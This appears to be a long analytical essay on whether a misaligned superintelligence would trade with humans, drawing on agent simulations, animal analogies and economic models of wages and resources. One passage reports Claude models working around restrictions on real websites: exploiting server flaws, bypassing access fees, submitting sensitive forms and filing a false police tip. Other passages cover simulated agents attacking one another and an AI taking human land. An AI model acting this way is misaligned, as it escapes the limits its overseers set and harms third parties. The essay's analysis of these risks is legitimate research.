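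These numbers are easy to over-interpret. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests as few as six trials per cell. A single word like "game" cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83.3 to 16.7 per cent, so the behaviour can hardly reflect a fixed preference. The test also offered no gains from trade, because neither agent could produce anything. Sharing was a gift, and attacking was the only way to get more. In a longer run with energy to gather and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o shared a lot and attacked only occasionally. Perhaps the most useful result is that the models behaved very differently even though all of them learned from large amounts of human text.

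In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) asked when agents start to exchange things. They ran 24 worlds of six agents each, using GPT and DeepSeek models, for up to 25 days, without telling the agents to trade. Each agent started with 38 units of energy and used 3 a day to keep running, plus a small amount each time it called the model. Each day there were three cybersecurity puzzles, worth 14, 22 and 34 units to whoever solved them.

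In a separate world without puzzles, the agents sent 83 messages and made no transfers. In the 12 main worlds, which had puzzles, they made 86 transfers, although two of those worlds had no transfers. Thirty-four of the transfers went to agents that couldn't pay the next day's charge, and 32 of those gave the recipient enough to pay it.

The researchers then made energy symbolic in four worlds, so that agents could still see and transfer it but no longer needed it to keep going. Transfers fell to 1, compared with 41 in the matched worlds where energy mattered. The agents still competed for access to the puzzles, with 89 contested elections for the job of assigning them. This fits the idea that exchange depends on what the other side needs. An agent that no longer needs energy has little reason to accept it in exchange for something else, and a superintelligence that no longer needed human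 work would likewise have little reason to trade for it.

But Zhang and Shang's agents could not take energy by force, and they all started out equal. Neither would be true of a superintelligence. The experiment still gave one hint of what power does. In half of the main worlds the election winner assigned the puzzles, and in the other half the system assigned them at random. Winners who could assign puzzles gave themselves more of the work, and inequality rose, though there were fewer days with no work assigned.

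A closer test would let a much stronger agent choose between paying a weaker one and robbing it. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) has some of what this test needs. Its agents can give energy away, fight or rob, and the chance of a successful robbery depends on the two agents' relative physical ability. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), agents differ in strength, which affects how much damage their attacks do, and in charisma, which affects whether others accept their trades. Both simulated worlds are very simple. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) criticises economic simulations of this general kind for being small and tightly constrained, often with two agents in a market with fixed rules.

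Some evidence also comes from outside simulations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. Some exploited basic software flaws to run commands on a server. Others submitted sensitive forms or used link-shortening services to get around limits in their own tools. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that one model sent a Philadelphia police site a false tip about a murder, and that agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the State Department processed. In most of the cases Anthropic describes, the model ran into a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped.

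One category bears more directly on trade. Some models got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. This is a small example of taking something instead of paying for it or giving up, though the models may have had no means of paying.

These cases are very weak evidence about a superintelligence. The models were trying to finish tasks people had given them, and there is no sign that they wanted the data for themselves. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and considers these cases much less serious than the break-ins during cybersecurity tests that it disclosed earlier in the year. A collection of failures also can't show how often models respected a restriction, which they may have done nearly every time. At most, the cases weaken the assumption that an AI that understands a price or a rule will therefore treat it as binding.

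## What human dealings with earthworms, ants and other animals show

Even if humans have something a superintelligence wants, dealing with them has to be worth the trouble. Nobody has seen a superintelligence make that choice, so people on both sides argue from how humans treat much weaker creatures. Earthworms are a good first example because they are useful to humans, nobody has ever made a deal with one, and soil scientists have measured both what they contribute and how farming affects them.

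### Useful without a deal

Earthworms help crops partly by releasing nitrogen from dead plants. In *Earthworms contribute significantly to global food production*, Fonte, Hsieh and Mueller (2023) estimated that worms account for about 6.5 per cent of the world's maize, rice, wheat and barley and 2.3 per cent of its legumes, together more than 140 million tonnes a year. They put the share of grain in sub-Saharan Africa at about 10 per cent.

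The estimate starts from experiments in containers and small enclosed plots, where worms increased plant growth by an average of 23.3 per cent. Fonte and colleagues multiplied that figure by factors for the crop, the soil's acidity and texture, the amount of nitrogen fertiliser and the number of worms. The fertiliser factor is 1.07 where farmers apply up to 30 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare a year, and 0.48 where they apply more. For wheat on loamy, slightly acidic soil with 50 worms per square metre, the formula gives a gain of about 15 per cent with little fertiliser and about 7 per cent with a lot. Farmers who use a lot of fertiliser gain less from worms because the fertiliser already provides some of the same benefits.

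The global total is a rough estimate, because many of the experiments used unrealistically high numbers of worms and most of the data on where worms live come from Europe and eastern North America. But even a third of it would be nearly 50 million tonnes of food a year.

Many farmers harm earthworms by ploughing, even though the worms are useful to them. Briones and Schmidt (2017), in *Conventional tillage decreases the abundance and biomass of earthworms*, combined 165 publications from 40 countries and found that unploughed fields had 137 per cent more earthworms on average than conventionally ploughed ones. *Pesticides and Soil Invertebrates*, a review of laboratory and field studies, found that every class of pesticide it covered also harmed soil animals.

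Farming as a whole is less destructive than those results might suggest. Betancur-Corredor, Zaitsev and Russell (2024), in *The impact of multiple agricultural land uses in sustaining earthworm communities*, compared farmed land with undisturbed grassland and forest. Cropland had 18 per cent fewer worms and 27 per cent fewer species, but pasture had more worms than undisturbed land. *Wheat field earthworms under divergent farming systems across a European climate gradient* found no significant difference between organic and conventional farms.

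Corrected data have also undermined an alarming estimate for Britain. Barnes, Robinson and Pearce-Higgins (2023), in *Collation of a century of soil invertebrate abundance data suggests long-term declines*, estimated that earthworm numbers there had dropped by 33 to 41 per cent over 25 years. Keith, Ashwood and colleagues, in *Are earthworms really in decline?*, checked the 91 original sources and corrected or amended the data from 70 of them. The figures taken from one source were a tenth of their true size. The corrections reduced the estimated decline from 1.6 per cent a year to about 0.3 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from no decline.

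A defender of coexistence can fairly say that worms have survived farming, but their protection is partial and mostly accidental. They do well under pasture because farmers grow grass there for cattle. A farmer deciding whether to plough thinks about weeds and the seedbed. Worms can't offer more nitrogen in return for less ploughing, or withhold it from a farmer who ploughs anyway, so their usefulness protects them only as far as the farmer knows and cares about it.

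Betancur-Corredor and colleagues suggest that exotic species, which often colonise disturbed land, may explain why some farmland has a greater weight of worms, and they warn that these species may replace native ones. The farmer gets looser soil either way. A superintelligence that benefited from humans as farmers benefit from worms might likewise care about the service and not about who provided it. It might also stop needing the place where the service happens, just as a builder who turns a field into a car park has no use for its worms.

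### Could people trade with ants?

Unlike worms, humans can negotiate. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) answers the sceptics' slogan by working out what ants could offer if people could negotiate with them. Most of it is work, which people couldn't get by killing the ants, since that would yield only their dirt and a few crumbs.

Grace lists 19 jobs that ants could do for people. They could clear buildup out of pipes, clean the outsides of tall buildings, carry glue to a crack, or dig a tunnel for a pipe so that nobody has to dig up the garden. They could look for leaks or smoke inside walls, or find explosives by smell. They could also help people by leaving the kitchen.

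Paying ants to clean looks affordable. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. Grace raises the offer to $5 because ants might need extra food to draw them away from foraging. To estimate how much they could clean, Grace uses meat ants, which take weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony strips a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot in three weeks, it moves about 70 grams a day, probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. Human cleaners in the US cost around $35 an hour.

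These are guesses, and they aren't quite consistent. Seventy grams a day would feed only about 35,000 ants, so the colony on the carcass was either much smaller than a million or also eating elsewhere. If it was smaller, ant labour would take even less food, which helps the argument.

Grace argues that humans don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate, and adds that ants may also lack the concepts a deal requires, or the memory to keep a promise made five minutes ago. None of this would stop a superintelligence from trading with humans, since the two could talk. It might have thoughts that no human could follow, but a deal needn't involve those. Grace points out that being able to tell ants "go over there and we won't kill you" would already achieve a lot.

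Grace concedes that the comparison is worse for humans in another way. Ants can do many things that people can't, whereas an AI may eventually be able to do everything people can. At that point humans would be less useful to the AI than talking ants would be to us. Grace hopes that AI might become very powerful well before then, leaving people with niche uses for a while, but this hope concerns the transition. If a system already outperformed people at nearly everything, its reason to hire them would have to be their comparative advantage, and their ability to talk removes only one obstacle to that.

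### What talking wouldn't fix

When Grace's essay appeared on LessWrong, several readers doubted that language was the real barrier. One argued that ants have the bodies for these jobs but not the minds. Another suspected that house ants might agree to leave and then come back within a week. In a later discussion, a critic said that an ant spy could never report whether a navy was building new submarines, because it wouldn't know what to look for. If ants' minds are the real barrier, humans might likewise fail to understand a job even when a superintelligence explained it clearly.

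One reader replied that most of the jobs on the list need only about a dog's level of understanding. The ants would have to learn what to do in a given situation, without knowing why anyone wanted it. Humans understand far more than that, and can also say what they would accept in return. This seems right for simple, repeated work, but it is less reassuring for work that the AI itself would find hard to describe.

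People also communicate with ants in a limited sense, mostly to deceive them, by putting out poisoned bait that smells like food. Being able to communicate lets the stronger side bargain or deceive, and a superintelligence fluent in every human language would be much better equipped to do both.

Another commenter proposed four conditions for trade with ant colonies:

- People could communicate with the colonies cheaply.
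- The colonies kept their bargains.
- There were useful jobs that they did reliably.
- No technology could do those jobs with fewer resources.

Grace's essay mostly addresses the first condition. The commenter thought a superintelligence would refuse to trade because of the last one, and gave the example of paying people to pedal generators. The people might understand the job, want it and turn up every day, but pedalling is a poor way to make electricity. The fourth condition also covers improved ants, such as a colony engineered to eat less and accept a smaller share.

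That condition is stricter than what comparative advantage requires, since the AI in the hamburger example gains by buying from a far less efficient person. Wasteful workers are a problem for the AI only when it can choose where the food and electricity go. A human then has to compete with other uses of the same resources, and would usually lose.

### Dogs, which can follow instructions

Dogs come closer to Grace's talking ants, because they learn commands, cooperate willingly and do work that people value. As an example of what dogs get in return, one commenter pointed to the film dog Lassie, who gets a biscuit and a scratch behind the ears however many millions her trainer makes. When people wanted more useful wolves, they bred them into dogs rather than offering them better terms.

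A dog owner in the same discussion defended Grace. The owner would happily give the dog a lot of treats to stop eating deer droppings, which can lead to expensive trips to the vet, but had no way to explain the offer. So at least some deals with animals do fail because the two sides can't communicate. But even if the dog could talk, it couldn't seek a better offer from someone else, and the owner would decide how many treats to offer. The dog would probably get little more than the fewest treats that would make the deal worthwhile for it.

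Dogs are often well fed and much loved, so being treated like dogs is hardly the worst future for humanity. But much of their treatment depends on affection, which a strictly misaligned AI would lack. People often kill dogs that have no owner or that attack people or livestock. Breeding can also make the animals that prosper quite unlike their ancestors. One reader imagined an AI that kept people in a reserve because it liked a few of their traits, and bred or engineered the other traits away. The AI would have preserved something, but people alive today might not count it as the survival of humanity.

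### Paying mosquitoes not to bite

In late 2025, a reader commenting on a post that attacked Krier's demonstration offered mosquitoes as a better test than ants. Suppose people could give mosquitoes a large supply of stored blood in exchange for never biting anyone again. The mosquitoes would have a reliable source of food, and people would be rid of the itching and many tropical diseases. Humans would want this deal even though they are vastly more powerful than mosquitoes. According to the commenter, it doesn't happen because mosquitoes can't make agreements.

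A critic answered that people may soon be able to kill every mosquito, and might do so even if trade were possible. The commenter replied that a rational agent chooses the easiest way to get what it wants. Eradication would be very difficult and would harm the environment, whereas blood could come from cattle or pigs. Better technology would presumably make both eradication and stored blood cheaper, so anyone who expects people to choose extermination has to explain why its cost would fall faster.

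That is a good reply about mosquitoes, but it stops working if progress makes eradication and supplying blood easier by the same factor. Suppose eradication takes 500 units of resources once and supplying blood takes 10 units a year. Eradication then breaks even after 50 years. If progress cuts both to a hundredth, they take 5 units and 0.1 units a year, and eradication still breaks even after 50 years.

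Now suppose the weaker side also occupies land that would be worth 1 unit a year to the stronger side.

| | Eradication, once | Blood, per year | Land gained, per year | Years for eradication to pay off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before progress | 500 | 10 | 1 | about 45 |
| After progress | 5 | 0.1 | 1 | about 4.5 |

Both now take less effort, to the same degree, but the land is worth as much as before. The commenter's argument compares the two efforts and leaves out what the stronger side would gain if the weaker side were gone. That gain is small for mosquitoes, since few people want to use a swamp. The critic thought it would be large for humans, who take up far more space and energy than a superintelligence would need to get rid of them. The superintelligence would have to kill them only once and could use their resources from then on.

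The mosquito deal is also unusual because people would be paying to end a harm. A reader of Grace's essay doubted that people would accept a similar offer from ants, and compared it to an offer from intruders who have settled in another country. Removing them would cost $20,000, and they offer to leave for $1,000. Most governments would refuse, even though paying is cheaper, because they would see it as extortion. A superintelligence needn't feel indignant at such an offer, but it might still refuse if paying would encourage other people to make trouble for money.

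### Most species aren't at war

The Effective Altruism Forum essay that predicts mutualism, avoidance or indifference between humans and a misaligned AI bases its optimism on the whole range of relations between species. Its examples of mutualism include bees, which people have good reason to keep alive because they pollinate crops. It also describes the gelada monkeys of Ethiopia, which let wolves wander among them even though their young would be easy prey. The leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away and catch rodents more easily near the monkeys, so they have learned to leave the infants alone.

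Jellyfish illustrate avoidance. They can hurt people and people can kill them, but a swimmer who meets one generally swims away. Plankton illustrate indifference, since people hardly ever think about them. The essayist imagines clever bees in 10,000 BC writing anxious papers about the rise of humans. The bees would have been right that there was a risk but would have overestimated it.

From cases like these, the essay infers that catastrophe is a small, perhaps negligible, share of the ways species interact, and that relations between humans and a misaligned AI would probably follow the same pattern. The examples are sound, but they don't support that inference. Suppose people share the planet with 10,000 other species. Of these, 9,900 live in places that people have no use for, and 1 in 100 of them dies out. The other 100 live on land that people want, and 60 of them die out. In all, 159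 species disappear, or only about 1.6 per cent. But a species on the wanted land still has a 60 per cent chance of disappearing, however many species are safe elsewhere.

These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters which group humans belong to. If most large goals require energy, land and materials, humans are in the second group, because they live on the land and use the energy. The essay acknowledges that indifference has been bad for many rainforest plants and animals, and that everything would depend on the AI's goals. One of its examples of a harmless goal is mastering the game of Go exhaustively. But Go has far more possible positions than there are atoms in the observable universe, so an AI with that goal could use any amount of computing power, like Minsky's machine working on the Riemann hypothesis.

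The count can also easily miss species that people wiped out long ago, because they have no relations with people now. The essay also measures catastrophe by species, noting that people kill huge numbers of mosquitoes without coming near a catastrophe for mosquitoes as a class. By that standard, a future in which most humans died and the rest survived somewhere remote could still count as a stable equilibrium.

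The friendlier cases also have limits. The essay itself describes the gap in power between the wolves and the monkeys as fairly small. The gap between people and bees is enormous, but beekeeping is not much of a bargain, because the bees have no say in the terms. As one critic of the comparison points out, beekeepers move hives wherever they like, take the honey and leave cheaper syrup, and destroy colonies that are sick or hard to manage. Bees get more protection than earthworms because people better understand what bees do.

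### When the trouble costs more than the work

The essay's most practical example is an AI that wants a rare species of orchid. It could build robots to search the world for the flowers, or hire people, who already have legs, hands and eyes. Whether hiring makes sense depends partly on transaction costs, and for a fast AI these could be large even when the wage is tiny.

Suppose a job takes a person an hour and would take the AI one second on one of its chips. Hiring the person saves the AI that second, but it has to write instructions a person can follow, which takes 0.2 seconds. While it waits, it keeps one ten-thousandth of the chip reserved for the unfinished project, which uses 0.36 seconds of chip time over the hour. Checking the result takes 0.3 seconds. One job in ten comes back wrong and the AI has to do it itself, which adds 0.1 seconds on average. Producing the person's payment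 takes another 0.1 seconds.

The second column of figures shows the same job after the AI has become ten times faster.

| Seconds of chip time | Original AI | Ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by hiring a person | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Writing instructions | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Waiting for an hour | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Checking the result | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Redoing failed jobs | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Paying the person | 0.10 | 0.01 |
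| Net result | −0.06 | −0.33 |

The original AI loses slightly by hiring the person. The faster one loses more than three times what the job is worth, because everything except the person has become quicker. As in the hamburger example, each improvement shrinks the gain, but the loss from waiting stays the same.

Some arrangements would avoid this loss. If the original AI could use one set of instructions for a hundred jobs, writing them would take only 0.002 seconds per job, and it would save about 0.14 seconds on each. The faster AI would still lose time. It would gain only if it found work that nothing else depended on, so that it could forget about the job until the result arrived. If waiting took none of its time, even a single job would save it 0.03 seconds. A superintelligence could probably find some work like that, such as collecting orchids it didn't need soon.

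Untrustworthy workers also reduce the gains from trade. Several readers of Grace's essay worried that some people would accept a job from an AI in order to sabotage it, and one guessed that 0.1 to 20 per cent would respond that way to an offer like "leave or die". If one worker in a hundred did damage that took 100 seconds of chip time to repair, the expected loss would be one second per job, as much as the original AI stood to save. A commenter raised a similar problem with chimpanzees, doubting that any service one could sell would be worth the $20,000 or more a year it takes to keep it, especially as it might attack its keeper at any moment.

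People face these difficulties with each other, too. One commenter said they weren't supervising ten master's students, and wouldn't even if the students were all smarter than them, because delegating takes work. Employers reduce that work by hiring people for months or years, so that they can explain the job once and learn whom to trust. An AI could do the same with humans, and could have a smaller, cheaper AI instruct them and check their work.

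Transaction costs are lowest for deals in which people hardly have to do anything. Grace's example, "go over there", takes one sentence to explain, and the AI can check the result by looking. Such a deal could be worth offering long after human labour had stopped being worth waiting for, provided that moving people took fewer resources than killing them. But the AI would be trading for their land, and whether they survived would depend on what was left for them where they went.

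## Whether the proceeds of trade would keep humans alive

Even if a superintelligence wants human work, finds it worth the trouble to hire people, and respects their property, people could still starve if the work pays less than they need to live on. Comparative advantage doesn't rule this out because it implies nothing about wages or the number of jobs, as *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out.

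### The most anyone would pay a human

Let *c* be the price of an hour of AI work, and let *f* be the fraction of the AI's hourly output that a person can produce in an hour. A buyer could get the person's hourly output from an AI for *c* times *f*, so nobody will pay the person more than that.

If an hour of AI work costs $1,000 and a person does a hundredth as much in that time, the person can earn at most $10 an hour. If AI becomes abundant and the price falls to $1, the person can earn at most one cent an hour, even though they work just as well as before.

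The fraction of an AI's work that a person can do varies between jobs, and people can earn the most where that fraction is highest, which is where their comparative advantage lies. If an hour of AI work costs $1,000, someone who does a hundredth as much accounting as an AI but a twentieth as much gardening could earn up to $50 an hour as a gardener. If it costs $1, they could earn at most 5 cents an hour.

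To live on wages, people have to earn their upkeep in the hours they can work. Suppose upkeep costs *u* dollars a day, a person works *h* hours a day, an AI-hour costs *c* dollars, and a person does a fraction *f* of an AI's work in an hour. Then *c* × *f* × *h* must be at least *u*. If upkeep is $20 a day and a person works ten hours at a hundredth of an AI's output, an AI-hour has to cost at least $200.

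The real limit is lower, because the buyer also pays the transaction costs and for anything the person wastes. Steve Newman, who blogs about AI, argues in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that most jobs use valuable inputs, and that nobody will give those to a person if an AI would make something better from them. Suppose the ingredients for a cake cost $20, and an AI ruins one cake in a thousand while a human baker ruins one in ten. On average, the AI wastes 2 cents of ingredients per cake and the baker wastes $2. If the AI's time costs less than $1.98 per cake, the baker couldn't get the job even by working for nothing.

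Formal models have the same ceiling on wages. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers whom AI can replace earn exactly the price of AI while firms are switching to it. Once AI is the cheaper input, they all end up helping to build AI.

A wage of one cent wouldn't necessarily mean starvation, since AI would make other things cheaper too. If the price of food fell as far as the price of AI-hours, people could buy as much food as before. Whether people could live on their wages therefore depends partly on whether AI gets cheaper faster than food and other necessities do.

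### Will computing power stay scarce?

In a March 2024 Noahpinion post, Noah Smith argues that AI work could stay expensive enough for people to earn a good living. This requires something that limits the supply of AI without limiting human work, and Smith suggests computing power, which human brains don't need.

Smith imagines a unit of computing power that could either provide a medical appointment worth $1,000 or do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. An appointment with a human doctor is worth $200. The AI is five times as good a doctor, but using it as a doctor means giving up the more valuable engineering, so the human gets the job.

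In this example an AI-hour costs $2,000 and the doctor's fraction is one fifth, so the ceiling on the doctor's fee is $400. A patient would pay at most $200 anyway, because the appointment isn't worth more than that to them. If the price of an AI-hour fell to $500, the doctor could charge at most $100, and at $5 only $1. The doctor's living therefore depends on AI-hours staying expensive.

When readers disagreed, Smith replied in an update to the post that more AI makes society richer, a richer society spends more on what AI produces, and the opportunity cost of using AI for minor jobs therefore goes "up and up and up, without limit". But AI is used for the most valuable jobs first, so as the supply grows, the extra AI goes to less valuable jobs. A buyer then only has to outbid whoever is using AI for the least valuable job that still gets done. AIs can also be copied. Whenever an hour of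 AI work sells for more than it costs to provide, someone can profit by adding chips and running more copies, which pushes the price down towards the cost of the chips and electricity.

Smith thinks chips will remain hard to make, and cites Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. But chip performance has grown faster, doubling about every two years under Moore's Law. Over 20 years at those rates, a factory becomes 32 times as expensive and its chips become 1,024 times as fast, so if it makes the same number of chips, the factory cost per unit of computing power falls to 1/32 of what it was. Either trend could break, but if both continue, computing should keep getting cheaper.

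Smith also makes an exception for energy, which is not specific to AI because people need it too. If the owners of AI could turn more energy into more AI, they might bid up the price of energy until humans couldn't afford fuel, manufactured goods or food. Something similar has happened on a smaller scale when markets supplied rich buyers far away. Smith mentions farms that take most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving households short, and cash crops that may have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

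The 2026 Noahpinion repost gives this exception more prominence. Smith now says the greater danger is that AI will use up the land and energy, rather than take everyone's jobs, and he supports laws to limit how much data centres can use. Newman had already objected that an argument of this kind is no longer economic. It began as a proof that people will always find work, and now relies on governments not letting them starve. Relying on governments may be reasonable while humans own the AIs, but a superintelligence that owned itself might respect existing property and still resist a new tax or a limit on its energy use.

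Trade already fails to feed some people. About a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished, and around a billion there can't afford a healthy diet. Wars and bad government cause some of this hunger, so it isn't all due to low productivity. But these people live in economies with markets, and having a comparative advantage in something, as everyone does, hasn't ensured that they can buy enough to eat.

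### What labour's share of income shows

Another argument for optimism is that workers have received roughly 50 to 60 per cent of national income for about two centuries, although machines have taken over nearly all the tasks people did in 1800. Automation makes goods cheaper, so people have money left to spend on things that still need workers. It also encourages investment in equipment that makes the remaining workers more productive, and it creates new jobs. For example, the printing press replaced copying by hand, but demand for books grew so much that far more people could become authors.

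Less skilled workers have also faced growing competition from people who were better than them at everything. Over three centuries, population growth, cities and global communications brought tens or hundreds of millions of extra people into the average person's labour market, and the average person got richer. Optimists expect the same from AIs, but AIs can be copied far faster than skilled people can be raised and trained, and the resources they need may differ greatly from what a person needs.

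The other difference is that past machines always left some essential work that only people could do. Economists count labour's steady share of income among the Kaldor facts, which are regularities in how rich economies grow. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review growth theory in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and conclude that once machines can do essentially all work, including making more machines, growth speeds up dramatically, labour's share falls, and the Kaldor facts stop holding.

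Recent data can't show who is right. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) put labour's share of income at 60 per cent today. They judge that AI's effects on the labour market have so far been fairly muted, which could mean that the effects will stay small or that a much bigger change has just begun. Their scenarios hardly diverge until after 2027, so figures from 2026 are consistent with either possibility.

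In the model's extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and labour's share of income falls to 45 per cent. Output is also 32 per cent higher than it would have been without AI, so workers as a group earn almost as much as they would have otherwise (45 per cent of 132 is about 59, compared with 60 per cent of 100). But wages end up 11.5 per cent lower than without AI in cognitive jobs and 34 per cent higher in other jobs, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The model leaves out rapid advances in robotics and stops at 2030, so it is of little use for predicting the effects of a superintelligence.

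Labour's share of income is a poor guide to whether humans would survive. If it fell from 60 to 0.6 per cent while output grew a hundredfold, total pay would stay the same. The share could also be high while many people were poor. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* raises the possibility that labour's share stays above zero only because a few top entertainers earn enormous sums.

### Models of full automation

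*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats work as a vast number of small tasks that differ in how much computing they take. People can do all the tasks, while machines can do all those below a certain level of difficulty, which rises over time. The tasks also depend on each other, so speeding up some has limited benefit while others lag behind.

As long as machines are plentiful and enough tasks still need people, people are the bottleneck and earn more than machines do. Automating another task raises output, which pushes wages up, but it also crowds people into the remaining tasks, which pushes wages down. If the stock of machines is fixed, the second effect eventually outweighs the first. If *K* is the quantity of machines and *L* the quantity of labour, measured in comparable units, people stop being the bottleneck once the automated share of tasks reaches *K*/(*K*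 + *L*), and from then on an extra worker adds no more to output than an extra machine.

In one of the paper's examples, there are ten machines for every worker. Wages rise until machines do about 80 per cent of tasks. When machines do about 83 per cent, wages start to fall sharply, by about 85 per cent in all, and when machines do 91 per cent, a worker earns the same as a machine. Someone who looked only at the first 80 per cent of tasks would have expected wages to keep rising.

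Korinek and Suh then let people save and build more machines, and simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, never all of them | Keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

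A superintelligence belongs in the AGI rows. The paper's starting values imply a wage of about 1.40 units of output, which full automation cuts by about 64 per cent, to 0.5. The exact drop means little, because it depends on how the model extends today's economy to one where machines can do everything, and other extensions would fit today's data just as well. Smith takes some comfort in the wage staying above zero. But the model doesn't include the price of food, so it can't show whether 0.5 is enough to live on.

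Wages do worse when Korinek and Suh add something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, that earns a tenth of total income. Wages then peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and after 25 years a worker earns no more than a machine. Scarce materials slow the building of machines, so automation eventually outpaces it. With the paper's standard values, the wage settles at 0.14 in the long run, compared with 0.5 when only labour is in fixed supply.

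Society could avoid some of this by reserving jobs such as priest or judge for humans. Alex Imas, the director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, suggests in the interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026) that human involvement may stay scarce and valuable in services where people want a person to be involved. This is plausible while the buyers are rich humans. A strictly misaligned AI would have no reason to care whether a human was involved in what it bought, so its spending wouldn't support such jobs.

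Restrepo (2025) is somewhat more hopeful in *We Won't be Missed*. Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do all valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. The paper calls a job a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Producing energy and advancing science may be examples. In the model, computers end up doing at least part of every bottleneck job.

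Computing power would keep growing while the number of people stayed the same, so if people alone did one of the bottleneck jobs, the economy would have more and more of everything except what they produced. It would do better to put some computers on that job too. Restrepo points out that Ricardo's theory allows for this, even though it seems to require people and AIs to specialise. When one country is much larger than the other, the large one can make both goods while the small one specialises.

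A person who works alongside the computers earns the value of the computing power they save. If replacing an hour of someone's best work takes three units of computing power, and each unit could produce $5 of output elsewhere, the person earns $15. People in jobs that computers haven't taken over earn less than the computing power needed to replace them is worth, because otherwise those jobs would be automated too. In this model, the value of a unit of computing power settles at a constant level in the long run. Smith is therefore right that it doesn't fall to zero, but wages stop growing while the economy keeps growing.

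Restrepo also shows that labour's share of income can't exceed humanity's share of all computing power, counting brains as computers. Estimates of a human brain's computing power range from about 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. The table uses 10¹⁷ for each of 8 billion people.

| Machine computing power (operations per second) | Highest possible labour share |
|---|---|
| 10²¹ (a recent estimate of today's total) | 99.9999% |
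| 10²⁷ | 44% |
| 10³⁰ | 0.08% |
| 10⁵⁴ (an estimate of the long-run limit) | less than 1 part in 10²⁷ |

The formula applies only once AI can do everything, so the first row doesn't describe the present economy. It shows how much computing would have to grow if replacing a person took as much computing as a brain performs. A superintelligence might need far less to replace a person. If it needed a thousandth as much, labour's share would drop just as far with a thousandth of the machines.

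Restrepo nevertheless proves that total wages would not fall below what they were before AI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people used to, they would produce as much as their old wages. If they had been earning less than that in the AI economy, their move would raise total output, which can't happen if the economy is already efficient.

The proof assumes that people and computing power are the only scarce resources. People in the zone would also need land and energy, and the AI economy could outbid them for both. Restrepo recognises this but expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI would help supply more land and energy.

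### Land, energy and the price of food

In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett is much less optimistic about scarce resources. Barnett models output as *Y* = *A* *Lᵃ* *Kᵇ* *Wᶜ*, where *A* is productivity, *L* is labour (including AIs that can replace workers), *K* is capital and *W* is land. Here *c* is land's share of income, not the price of an AI-hour, and the three exponents add to 1. If labour and capital both grow by some factor while land stays fixed, wages are multiplied by that factor to the power −*c*.

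If land's share of income is 10 per cent, a thousandfold increase in both workers and capital would cut wages in half, and a millionfold increase would cut them to a quarter. This decline is slow enough that doubling productivity would offset the first loss. Wages fall much faster if land's share is larger. At 30 per cent, a thousandfold increase would leave about an eighth of the original wage.

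So the prediction depends on innovation slowing down, and Barnett argues that eventually it must. Growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Wages might rise for a long time before such a limit mattered. Barnett guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

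When all workers are human, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because people would die, labour would become scarcer, and wages would recover. AIs that can do the same work remove this limit, because they can keep working at a wage too low to feed a person.

Energy gives a rough idea of where human pay could end up. A person needs about 2.4 kilowatt-hours of food energy a day. Suppose chips are so plentiful that an hour of AI work costs only the one kilowatt-hour of electricity it uses, and that a person does a hundredth as much work per hour. Ten hours of human work are then worth at most 0.1 kilowatt-hours, or about 4 per cent of the energy in the person's daily food. Cheaper energy doesn't close the gap, because it lowers the person's pay along with the cost of the food. Growing the food widens the gap, because crops store only a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on them,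 and solar panels on the same field could run many chips.

These numbers are based on the assumptions that people have nothing to sell except their work and that chips are no longer scarce. If Smith is right about chips, an AI-hour could cost far more than its electricity, and people could live on their wages for as long as the shortage lasted. But a defender of coexistence would need the shortage to last indefinitely, and a superintelligence short of chips would work hard to make more.

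### Horses after the engine

Pessimists often cite horses as workers whose comparative advantage didn't save them. The United States had about 20 million horses around 1912 and only about 4.5 million in 1959. The number has since risen to around 6.65 million, now that people keep horses largely for pleasure. There are about 40 per cent fewer horses worldwide than in 1890, and about 90 per cent fewer in Europe.

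Horses could still pull things, and according to Smith their food was getting cheaper. But they also took up urban land and human attention, and people could make more money by using both for something else. A population can fall like this without mass slaughter if owners stop breeding replacements. A similar decline among humans could also be peaceful and might still leave very few people.

Horses were property and were never free to refuse a trade, so their decline doesn't refute Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage. But they might have declined even if they had been free.

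If a horse in 1920 had owned itself and been free to turn down any job, it still couldn't have charged more for haulage than lorry owners did, and it would have had to rent a stable in a city where garage owners paid more for the space. Being free to refuse work wouldn't have given it anywhere to live. If it had owned a pasture, it could have lived on the grass without competing with lorries.

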